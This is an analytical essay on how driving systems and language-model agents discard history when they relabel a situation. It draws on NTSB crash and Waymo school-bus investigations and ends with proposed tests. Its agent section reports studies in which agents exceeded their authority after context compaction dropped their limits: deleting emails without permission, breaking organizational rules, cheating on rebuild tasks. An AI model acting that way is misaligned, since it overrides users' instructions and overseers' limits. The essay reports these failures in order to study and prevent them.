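The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes that show how these weaknesses affect cars already on sale. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into a Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. The NTSB gave the Ford drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of each crash.

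Adaptive cruise control or automatic emergency braking might have slowed the cars. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles, which Ford defines as those its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB it was concerned that the system would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles. Automatic emergency braking has no such cutoff, but it requires high confidence from the camera and radar combined. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stopped Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from radar alone, and its confidence was too low for it to request braking.

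The cruise control rule makes the response depend on the object's history. Suppose a car ahead stops, and the tracker loses it and starts a new track. The new track contains no movement, so the cruise control could ignore a vehicle it had been following moments earlier. The NTSB does not report this in either crash, but a history reset could cause harm this way even if the label never changed.

Braking 0.4 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only from 71 mph to about 65. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was 209 feet away and needed about 189 feet to stop, using the NTSB's assumptions of 1 g of braking and a 0.2-second delay. The sensors might not have been able to detect the Hyundai then, because another car had just swerved around it and could have blocked the view.

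The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond what Ford's emergency braking could handle. When Ford built these cars, US government safety ratings tested emergency braking for stopped vehicles at no more than 25 mph, and European ratings tested it at up to about 50 mph. A new federal standard requires cars to avoid hitting stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph and pedestrians at up to 45.4 mph, which is slightly faster than the Tempe car was going. The original deadline for most vehicles was September 2029, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to extend it.

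Above 62 mph, the standard requires emergency braking to activate but not to prevent the collision. Slowing the car could still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

Ford's emergency braking uses the same forward camera and radar as BlueCruise, so it is not an independent channel in the sense of the Munich design. Both functions can fail when both sensors detect an object poorly. Drivers can also turn emergency braking off while BlueCruise is running, although it was on in both crashes. The NTSB recommended that Ford require it to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

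### The cost of braking for nothing

Ford's concern about false alarms is reasonable, because needless braking can hurt people. In an investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords, NHTSA received 1,294 complaints of unexpected emergency braking and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers another 295,125 Hondas, with three crashes, eight injuries and 475 separate reports, or about one report for every 620 vehicles. These figures don't measure the false-alarm rate, because many drivers never complain and some of the braking may have been justified.

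Pan and colleagues simulated staged encounters, and their system braked in 799 of the 71,497 crossings that would have ended harmlessly, or about one in 89. At that rate, a city car that met several such crossings an hour would make a needless emergency stop every day or two of driving. The simulations also left out many causes of false alarms. Steam from a manhole and drifting plastic bags reflect laser pulses, and a radar echo from a bridge can look like a stopped car.

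Physical measurements can remove some of these without a label. Pan and colleagues ignore very small objects and set a higher minimum size for those that don't touch the ground. That should exclude many bags, but a large cloud of steam could meet the minimum. A classifier that recognizes steam would prevent a needless stop. But it might also mistake a person in the steam for part of the cloud, so a label should be very reliable before it can cancel braking altogether.

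How certain the system should be before it brakes depends on how harmful a collision and a needless stop would each be. If a collision would do C units of harm and a needless stop F units, braking is the better choice when the probability of a collision exceeds F/(F + C). Suppose a collision is 999 times as harmful as a needless stop on an empty street, but only 19 times as harmful as one on a highway with traffic close behind. The threshold is then 0.1% on the street and 5% on the highway. The object's label is still useful because it can change the estimates of both probability and harm.

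The car can also brake more gently when the evidence is weak. Slowing from 45 to 35 mph at 2 metres per second squared takes 2.2 seconds and reduces the emergency stopping distance from 37 to 24 metres. If the Tempe car had been travelling at a steady 45 mph and slowed this way when its lidar first detected Herzberg, it would have reached the point of impact about 1.2 seconds later than if it had kept its speed. At her walking speed, she would have been 2 metres further across the road, perhaps enough to get clear even if the car never braked hard. But the car would also have to slow down for every unidentified object on the roadway ahead, including those that never enter its lane.

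## Software agents that re-plan when they relabel a situation

Software that doesn't control a vehicle can also act on a label that keeps changing. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching server logs or sending email, and receives the results. Its plan depends on its situation label, a summary judgement of its circumstances such as "the fault is fixed".

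A software agent has observations, a situation label, a plan, and any warnings or promises still in force. The equivalent of the Tempe fault occurs when the label changes and the agent builds a new plan from the new label alone. The earlier observations may still be in its files, as Herzberg's positions may have been in Uber's software, but they no longer affect what the agent does next.

Suppose an operations agent looks after a company's servers. At 2:10 a.m., it receives an alert about thousands of failed requests to the billing server.

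| Time | New evidence | Situation label | Plan built from the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | Failed requests; an employee's account has signed in from two countries within ten minutes | Intrusion | Lock the account, save the logs, promise the security team a report |
| 2:25 | Someone changed a firewall rule just before the failures began | Misconfiguration | Restore the rule, undo the emergency lock, check that requests succeed |
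| 2:40 | The requests carry the signature of the company's own load-testing tool | Test traffic | Mute the alert, close the incident |

Both changes of label are reasonable because each fits the new evidence about the requests, but neither a firewall rule nor a load test explains why an account signed in from two countries. Under the second plan the agent unlocks the account, under the third it closes the incident, and the security team never gets its report. A sound plan at 2:40 would mute the traffic alert and keep the account locked until someone had explained the logins.

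A tracker can use a measured position under any label, but some of an agent's warnings depend on the label. For example, a warning not to restart the server because that could destroy traces of the attacker no longer applies if there was no attacker. So the agent can't carry everything forward when it relabels a situation. It has to distinguish warnings that depend on the label from those that depend on observations that are still unexplained.

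### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was travelling in the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, a staff member in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

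The NTSB hasn't determined the cause, but this incident looks like the fault in the trace. The car had a reason to stop, received a new label and made a new plan that was wrong given the extended stop arms. The NTSB's account doesn't cover what the software did with its own evidence. The software may have discarded that evidence when the human's answer arrived, or kept it and given the answer more weight. The evidence may also have been weak from the start, which would explain why the software sent the question to a human. Only the first possibility would be a history reset. The account also doesn't explain why the human's answer was wrong.

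Waymo robotaxis had already passed stopped school buses illegally at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to Texas officials cited in Shepardson's Reuters report, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars and said that a software issue had contributed to their slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding. Waymo's statement did not explain why the cars abandoned a correct response. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes, cautions that the root cause is unknown and expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added an incident from March 25 to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

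### What agents lose when they summarize

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software running the agent usually has a model summarize the history, then continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. Like a new label, the summary can become the only basis for the agent's next plan.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an email agent to suggest messages to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. It then received a scripted message to continue, which did not give permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In one of these, the summary had dropped the instruction and redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which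 is close to a new situation label replacing a warning.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The missing instruction therefore explains much of the failure, and the new description of the task may explain some of the rest.

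A long history can weaken an agent's attention to its rules even if nothing deletes them, so a test of compaction has to separate its effect from that of length. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) does this with tasks in which an agent receives a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, does a long stretch of harmless work and then gets a request that would break the rule. With the full history, none of the seven models tested broke a rule. After compaction, they broke rules in 30% of runs. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The model broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary.

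*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment. Agents exceeded their authority in 87% of cases when a shortened history omitted the limits on what they could do, and in none when the shortened history kept them.

In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of an organization's own rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told, rose by only 6. The warning about the logins is like an organization's own rule because it exists only in the agent's working record.

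Estimates of how much agents lose vary widely. The summarizers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of the instructions on average. However, most were open models, and the researchers had inserted the instructions into long transcripts, many stitched together from separate conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' requirements.

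The losses were uneven, though. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. A model can continue without a prohibition, but it needs the prohibition to continue correctly.

In another test, three leading models from early 2026 had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary drew on the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely reappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules did not cause them to start.

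### Verdicts and plans that change

The experiment closest to the trace tested agents that investigate security alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company network activity that included a staged attack. Agents received 1,247 alerts one at a time, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, an agent searched the surrounding records, then either dismissed the alert or escalated it to a human analyst. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, but followed different procedures.

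The Self-Refine procedure has the agent review its own verdict. The review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. In 74 of the 95 cases, the agent changed the label without retrieving a new record. Most of these reversals turned dismissals into escalations, which wasted analysts' time but did not hide an attack.

Another procedure, Chain-of-Verification, has the agent write and answer questions that check its verdict. This review turned 79 escalations into dismissals. The number of attack alerts the agent correctly escalated fell from 121 to 67.

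These errors resemble the label flicker in Tempe more than the history reset. The agent still had the records but interpreted them differently the second time, so preserving the evidence would not by itself have prevented the errors.

Rebuilding a plan can also remove steps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared web-browsing agents' plans, made before and after exploring a site, with plans that humans considered right. When agents wrote their plans in a formal planning language, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5% after exploration, but the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals with the new plans. Some missing steps had presumably become unnecessary, so a shorter plan is evidence of a lost warning only if the warning still applied.

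None of these experiments holds an agent's observations fixed, changes only its situation label and measures what disappears from the plan. The link between the Tempe fault and software agents is therefore an analogy. The compaction studies show that agents break rules after losing them, and Tsegai and colleagues show that verdicts can change without new evidence. Paired tests would be needed to establish whether relabelling itself makes agents drop warnings.

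### Clinging to the first label

An agent that never changed its label would avoid this fault but have a worse one. *CLIMB* (2026) tested models on simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 identified about twice as often the condition whose findings came first in the consultation as it did the other, although it was instructed not to stop at a single diagnosis.

An agent that stops early also misses evidence it could have used. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too soon and showed the model the evidence it would have received by continuing. With that evidence, models ranked the right diagnosis first in 49.2 to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model.

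The same problem occurs in computer operations. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes 48,000 simulated investigations of cloud-computing faults, run with six open models. Its list of 16 common reasoning failures includes settling on one explanation too early and failing to withdraw a claim that later evidence contradicts.

An agent must be able to revise its labels because evidence about one part of a system can change the meaning of evidence about another. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) makes this point about diagnosis in general. A slow database may look like the cause of an outage until the agent finds that another program is flooding it with requests. The measurements of the database are still correct, but its slowness is now seen as an effect of the fault rather than its cause. The operations agent was likewise right to stop blaming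 an intruder for the failed requests. If it had kept its first label, it might have shut down a legitimate test and left a harmless server offline.

A permanent record can make agents cling more to an early label if it contains labels as well as observations. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes simulated medical teams whose early notes strongly influenced later conclusions, even after contrary evidence arrived. Hiding the early notes reduced this effect. The agents changed their beliefs most reliably when a moderator or a prompt made them address a contradiction explicitly. The repair therefore has to preserve observations while keeping their first interpretation open to revision.

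### Storing reasons apart from conclusions

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In 1979, Jon Doyle published a truth-maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when those reasons fail. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a compact version of it. Each reason has the form

(I, O, c),

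which means that the system holds conclusion c if it holds everything in the list I and nothing in the list O. I contains the supporting beliefs, and O contains the exceptions. A reason with both lists empty makes c a basic belief, such as a direct observation. The system also requires every belief to trace back to valid reasons without going in a circle.

The operations agent's record could contain these reasons:

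| Supporting beliefs (I) | Exceptions (O) | Conclusion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The account signed in from two countries within ten minutes |
| The requests carry the load-testing tool's signature | No test was scheduled | The failed requests are test traffic |
| The account signed in from two countries within ten minutes | Someone has verified an innocent explanation | Warning: the account may be compromised |
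| The failed requests are test traffic | Warning: the account may be compromised | Close the incident |

At 2:40, the system accepts that the requests are test traffic. The warning still holds because its reason doesn't depend on the requests, so the system does not conclude that the agent should close the incident. If the employee was using a service that routes traffic through another country, the exception applies, the system drops the warning, and the agent may close the incident. If that explanation later proves false, the system withdraws it and automatically restores the warning.

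When two beliefs contradict each other, a second part of Doyle's system traces them back to the assumptions they depend on and retracts one of those assumptions, leaving the basic beliefs unchanged. An agent built this way could drop the label "misconfiguration" while keeping the record that someone had changed the firewall rule.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson approached the problem differently in 1985. Their theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials, sets conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, above all that it should be as small as possible. If K is a set of beliefs and α a new one, the theory treats revision as two steps:

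K revised by α = (K contracted by not-α) + α.

Contraction removes just enough from the agent's beliefs, K, to stop them from implying that the new belief, α, is false. Expansion, written as a plus sign, then adds α. To accept that the requests are test traffic, the agent must give up any belief that they came from an attacker. It can keep its beliefs about the logins, because they are compatible with a load test. Building a new plan from the label alone in effect discards much more than the new evidence requires.

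The two schools disagreed about whether storing reasons is worthwhile. Gärdenfors argued that keeping track of them takes far more work than it saves, because people seldom have to withdraw the justification for a belief. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not compared the work each approach requires. If the reasons have no exceptions, an update takes time proportional at worst to the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much less. Exceptions can make the worst case exponential. But AGM needs a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, and Doyle argued that keeping this ranking up to date should take about as much work if it captures the same information as the reasons.

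Gärdenfors's argument is also less persuasive for an agent that relabels an incident twice in half an hour, because such an agent's justifications often fail. A record of a few dozen observations and warnings is so small that the computing it requires hardly matters.

Getting the reasons right is harder. Doyle's program did not interpret the content of its beliefs and relied on another program to supply the links between them. *PACMI* (2026) and *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) apply truth maintenance to the memories of language-model agents, where a language model has to infer these links from ordinary text. In *TRACE* (2026), a model first proposes many pairs of statements in which the later one might invalidate the earlier, then checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't cancel an existing itinerary, but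 a confirmed change of destination can. *TRACE* may miss some links because both steps rely on a model's judgement.

### A log that survives re-planning

In practice, the agent can keep a log of observations and open warnings outside its plan and its summaries. Each observation has a time, a source and a note of how the agent obtained it. The note matters because an agent can create its own misleading evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes an agent that tests a connection using the wrong port, gets a real failure and treats it as a symptom of the fault. Each warning or promise lists the observations behind it and what would settle it. The situation label is a separate entry that the agent can change at any time.

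When the label changes, the software gives the planner the new label and every open warning. The new plan must either deal with each warning or close it for a stated reason. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) similarly recommends requiring later revisions to address unresolved checks.

An agent can have access to its stored history without making good use of it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model did significantly better at its tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's average score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not report whether the file helped agents follow their rules.

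Putting the open entries directly in the model's context works better. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy users' standing instructions into a list, which the software attached to each summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. But this method copies only from the user's messages, so it would preserve an order not to delete anything and miss the suspicious logins, which the agent found itself.

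Tsegai and colleagues built a system, AIDA, that keeps evidence and verdicts in a ledger. One part of AIDA gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges that verdict without seeing the private reasoning behind it, and a third decides the case or asks for more evidence. All entries stay in the ledger, so a later round can reverse a verdict without erasing the evidence behind it. AIDA can dismiss an alert only after finding positive evidence that the alert is harmless or completing enough of the investigation.

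AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, while the best ordinary procedure missed 40.4%. This is encouraging, but the comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the ledger's contribution. The researchers had also used failures on these same alerts to guide AIDA's design, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of activity.

The rule about dismissal guards against dismissing real attacks after searches find nothing. An agent using ReAct, which alternates reasoning with searches, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty search can mean that nothing happened or that the agent looked in the wrong place. "No further suspicious activity found" should therefore not close the login warning unless the log also shows that the agent searched the right accounts and times.

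A log that only grows can also cause harm. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with append-only memories did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed, and that revoking the contradicted entries kept agents accurate. A better log keeps old entries for inspection but marks them as superseded, so the planner doesn't treat them as current. If the employee's account was locked at 2:10 and unlocked at 2:25, the planner should treat it as unlocked.

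Designers must also decide whose report is enough to close a warning. In Austin, a log of this kind would have recorded the remote answer as a new observation, with its source, beside whatever the car had detected. If the car had clearly detected extended stop arms, a remote answer of "No" would have contradicted that evidence without explaining it. The software could then have asked again or waited until the arms folded. This would cause occasional delays when the remote staff were right and the car was wrong.

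Stricter closing rules can also overload people with alarms. AIDA sent analysts 18.4% of alerts, while the ordinary procedures sent 8.5 to 14.0%. But 18.0% of the alerts in this test were attacks. By the researchers' figures, about 218 of the 230 alerts that AIDA sent to analysts were real attacks, so most of the extra alerts were attacks that the other procedures would have dismissed.

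## How to test for lost history

A driving system can discard an object's history and still score well on the metrics developers usually report. Most of these metrics measure whether labels and positions are correct in each frame, or whether an object keeps its track number. They don't measure how many of the object's past positions reach the forecast.

### What the usual scores leave out

Frame-by-frame accuracy is the share of frames with the right label, so the order of the frames doesn't affect it. Suppose two detectors watch a woman pushing a bicycle for ten frames, and the right label is "pedestrian". One detector calls her a pedestrian for six frames and a bicycle for the last four. The other starts with "pedestrian" and switches every two frames. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first changes her label once and the second four times. If the software discards her history after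 each change, it can collect six positions with the first detector but never more than two with the second.

According to *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3* (2026), researchers usually score object outlines in video one frame at a time and then average the results, so the score shows little about how well a system handles objects that disappear and return.

Tracking scores do compare frames. The simplest is the count of identity switches. An older combined score, MOTA, adds these switches to the other errors. In *NetTrack* (2024) the formula is

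MOTA = 1 − (missed boxes + false boxes + identity switches) / real boxes.

IDF1 pairs each real object with the one track that fits it best and counts everything outside that pairing as an error:

IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN).

IDTP is the number of boxes that agree with the pairing, IDFP is the number of tracked boxes that don't, and IDFN is the number of real boxes that the paired track doesn't cover. Researchers still report both scores, as in *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency* (2026).

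HOTA gives equal weight to finding objects and to keeping their identities. For every correct box c, A(c) compares the boxes on the real object with the boxes in c's track. It is the number of boxes in both sets divided by the number in either. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking methods, gives the score as

HOTA = √(sum of A(c) / (correct boxes + missed boxes + false boxes)),

averaged over 19 levels of strictness about how well the boxes must fit.

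*HOTA* (2020), the paper that introduced this score, points out that IDF1 can fall when detection improves. If a tracker follows the woman for six frames and then loses her, its IDF1 is 0.75. If it finds her in all ten frames but gives her a new track number after the sixth, its IDF1 is only 0.60, although the second tracker is safer. The HOTA score is 0.60 for the first tracker and 0.72 for the second.

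MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA all depend on labels as well as tracking. Li, Danelljan and colleagues explain in *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) that researchers designed these scores for one kind of object, then extended them by grouping results by predicted label and scoring each class separately. In one of their examples, a tracker that followed an object perfectly but gave it a slightly wrong class scored 0 on all three, while a tracker that gave the right class but did not track the object at all scored 33 out of 100 on MOTA and IDF1 and 44 on HOTA. Yet a car that mislabels a van as a bus can still use the van's tracked path to avoid it.

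Their own score, TETA, groups predictions by location instead. Each real box collects the predicted boxes that overlap it sufficiently, whatever their labels. TETA is then the average of three separate scores, for localization, association and classification:

TETA = (LocA + AssocA + ClsA) / 3.

LocA is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct, false and missed boxes. ClsA is the same ratio for labels. AssocA is the average of A(c). Results for common classes such as cars would outweigh those for rare ones if labels were ignored completely, although that would be simpler.

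The table shows these scores for four designs that receive the same ten boxes, all in the right place, whose label switches every two frames. IDF1, HOTA and the second count of switches ignore class.

| Design | Switches, scored by class | Switches, ignoring class | IDF1 | HOTA | TETA | Positions the forecast can use in frame 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One track, all of it used | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 10 |
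| One track, earlier positions withheld after each label change | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 2 |
| One track per label, resumed when the label returns | 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 6 |
| New track at each label change | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 2 |

The first three designs get the same scores when tracking is scored by class, although one of them switches the woman back and forth between two tracks. Scoring without regard to class reveals that split. But the second design, which works like Uber's, still gets the same result as the first on every tracking score. Only the last column separates them, and a developer can obtain its values only by recording how much history the forecast uses.

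### Rules that a recording must satisfy

Developers can also write down what may and may not change between frames, then have a program search recordings for violations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who found the person whose label changed from cyclist to pedestrian within a tenth of a second, created a language for such rules called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a reason for it. One of their rules requires a newly detected object to have a class within one second and then to keep that class until it disappears. In symbols:

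□ ∀id₁@x. [(C(id₁) = 0 ⇒ ψ₁) ∧ (C(id₁) > 0 ⇒ ψ₂)]

ψ₁ = ◇(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □ ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ∧ C(id₂) > 0))

ψ₂ = □ ∀id₃. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ id₃ = id₁) ⇒ C(id₁) = C(id₃))

□ means "in every frame from now on" and ◇ means "in some frame from now on". C is an object's class, or 0 if it has none. The expression @x stores the moment when the rule picks out an object, so τ − x is the number of seconds since then and F − x is the number of frames. The top line applies ψ₁ to every object without a class and ψ₂ to every object with one. Under ψ₁, the object must have a class within a second and in every frame after that. Under ψ₂, the object's class must stay the same in every later frame.

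Read literally, the formula ψ₁ is slightly stricter than the sentence because it also requires an object that starts without a class to stay in view until the recording ends. A tester would need to add an exception for objects that leave earlier.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest, in words only, that developers could relax the rule by requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. The tester would then need to know the object's true class, whereas the strict rule only requires comparing labels with each other.

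The relaxed rule would also permit a dangerous pattern in which the label is repeatedly "pedestrian" for four frames and then "bicycle" for one. Every group of five consecutive frames would contain four right labels, but software that discards history after each label change would never have more than four positions to estimate velocity from. With the position error of 0.2 metres used earlier, the typical velocity error would be 0.9 metres per second, about two-thirds of the woman's walking speed.

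A rule about labels can also fail a safe system, because a label change does no damage to the history if the forecast keeps using it. It would be more direct to write a rule about the history itself. STPL lets users add functions, so H could be the number of past positions that the forecast uses:

□ ∀id₁@x. ○ ∀id₂. ((id₁ = id₂ ∧ C(id₁) ≠ C(id₂)) ⇒ H(id₂) ≥ H(id₁)),

where ○ means "in the next frame". In words, if an object keeps its track number and changes its label, the forecast must not have less history than before. This formula is a proposal and does not come from the STPL paper.

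The rule would miss objects that get a new track number. Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid the need for reliable track numbers by treating boxes that overlap between frames as the same object. But they also require the boxes to have the same class, so their version would skip the frames in which the label changes. A tester would have to drop that condition or identify the objects by hand.

On real data, the strict rule caught the relabelled person in the six KITTI frames, where the label returned to "cyclist" in the fourth. A larger test used a different rule, that if a confidently detected object disappears when it isn't near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. The researchers applied this rule to KITTI's labels, which serve as the correct answers for training and testing, and found inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images,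 the program found three inconsistent frames in less than two seconds. The larger test is good evidence that written rules can find errors in data that researchers rely on, but it doesn't measure how often detectors break the rule about classes.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that checks similar rules while a system is running. The program stores as many recent frames as a rule needs and evaluates the rule as soon as each new frame arrives. It can therefore handle only rules that need a limited number of past and future frames. The rule "an object keeps its class until it disappears" has no such limit, but "an object has the same class as in the previous frame" needs only two frames and would reveal the same changes.

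Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the program in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing in poor light and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. One rule required confidently detected objects to have been present in the previous frame, and the other required an object's successive boxes to overlap by at least 30%. Neither rule checked labels. A check took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten, far less than the 100 milliseconds between lidar frames. The researchers did not report how many faults the rules caught.

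### Alarms and flip rates

Ordinary program code can do much of this without a special language. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed short functions that examine a model's inputs and outputs and flag possible errors. One type flags an object that disappears and reappears too quickly. Another flags a classification that switches from A to B and back to A within a set time.

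The researchers manually checked 50 random alarms from each of six such functions. Depending on the function, 88% to 100% of the alarms pointed to real errors in the model's output. Some of those errors were among the model's most confident outputs, so a system that flagged only low-confidence outputs would have missed them. Each function took at most 60 lines of code.

The alarms also helped with training. When the researchers used them to choose which images from a street camera's video people should label, a detector reached a fixed accuracy with 40% fewer human labels. In another test, the software corrected the flagged outputs, and training on the corrections raised the detector's score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without new human labels.

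These results are limited as evidence about driving. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker alarm on their driving data because the recordings had only two frames per second, and they tested the A-to-B-to-A check on heart rhythms. Checking the alarms also shows only how many are justified, not how many errors the alarms miss.

Newer studies measure label changes directly. For each track, *Beyond Benchmarks*, the 2026 traffic-sign study, uses

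consistency = frame pairs with the same label / all consecutive frame pairs

and then averages over all tracks with at least five frames. The flip rate is one minus the consistency. The paper warns that a system that always gives the same wrong label has perfect consistency, and its own results show the risk. When the researchers replaced voting with a rule that locked a label on confidence alone, consistency was 98.76%, compared with 97.77% for a version that voted but never locked labels. But accuracy was lower, at 62.64% compared with 65.17%, because the software sometimes locked a brief mistake.

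This measure can also miss label changes when they break tracks. In the ten-frame example, a single track has four label changes in nine transitions, a flip rate of 44%. If each label change starts a new track, every track has only two frames, so none is long enough to count. If each label has its own track, only the six-frame "pedestrian" track counts, and its flip rate is zero. Testers should count label changes along the real object's path, whatever tracks the system assigned to it.

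Other consistency measures follow places rather than objects. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for computer-generated driving video, measures how often pixels change label between frames, excluding the edges of regions, where changes are expected. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) compares the labels of cells in an occupancy grid and scores moving and stationary objects separately. A cell's label should change when a pedestrian leaves it, so such a score cannot show whether the system still connects her new cell with the old one.

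### Changing only the labels

All these methods rely on label changes that happen on their own. To find out what the changes cause, a tester has to create them while holding everything else fixed. The following test is a proposal, though published studies already use many of its parts.

1. Record a scene in which an object crosses the car's path, and save the position, size and time of every detection.
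2. Replay the detections with one label throughout, such as "bicycle".
3. Replay them again with the label "other" for the first two seconds and "bicycle" from then on.
4. Compare the two runs once both have the label "bicycle".

At the third "bicycle" frame of the second run, both runs have the same current label and have received the same positions, so any difference in the estimated velocity must come from the earlier labels. With the same position error as before, the typical velocity error is about 0.06 metres per second for an estimate from 23 positions and 1.4 metres per second for an estimate from three. Over a three-second forecast, those velocity errors put the predicted position off by about 0.2 and 4.2 metres.

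The forecasts needn't be identical even in a system that works properly. A tracker that keeps several possible classes may reasonably assign a lower probability to "bicycle" after the object has been labeled "other" for two seconds, but its velocity estimate should hardly change.

The tester can tell the three kinds of reset apart by recording the track number, velocity estimate and forecast, then finding the first of these that the label change disrupts.

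To measure a rule's effect, the tester needs four runs, one for each combination of with or without the rule and with or without label changes. Suppose the forecast errors are as follows.

| Software | Constant label | Changing label |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps history after a label change | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |
| Drops history after a label change | 0.3 m | 4.2 m |

Changing labels adds 0.5 metres when the software keeps the object's history and 3.9 metres when it does not. The 3.4-metre difference is the effect of discarding the history. Uber's re-simulation of the Tempe crash could not provide this figure.

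The last measurement is the delay in braking. A replay can measure when the planner first requests braking, but not what happens next, because braking would have changed the recorded positions. After that request, the tester needs a simulator that recalculates the scene.

### When to change the label, and how often

It is better to test a label change at each frame of the scene in turn than at random moments, because a single change may delay braking only if it falls within a short window. Suppose a planner normally starts braking 2.1 seconds before impact, and the software needs five positions, covering 0.4 seconds, to detect that someone is crossing. A label change then delays braking only if it falls between 2.5 and 2.1 seconds before impact. A change at a random moment in the last five seconds has an 8% chance of falling in that window, so ten such runs would all miss the fault 43% of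 the time.

The tester should use a separate set of runs for repeated label changes, raising the chance of a change per frame from zero to perhaps 30%. Independent random changes are easy to generate, but the changes in Tempe came in bursts, so the tester should also use label sequences that a real classifier produced for difficult objects.

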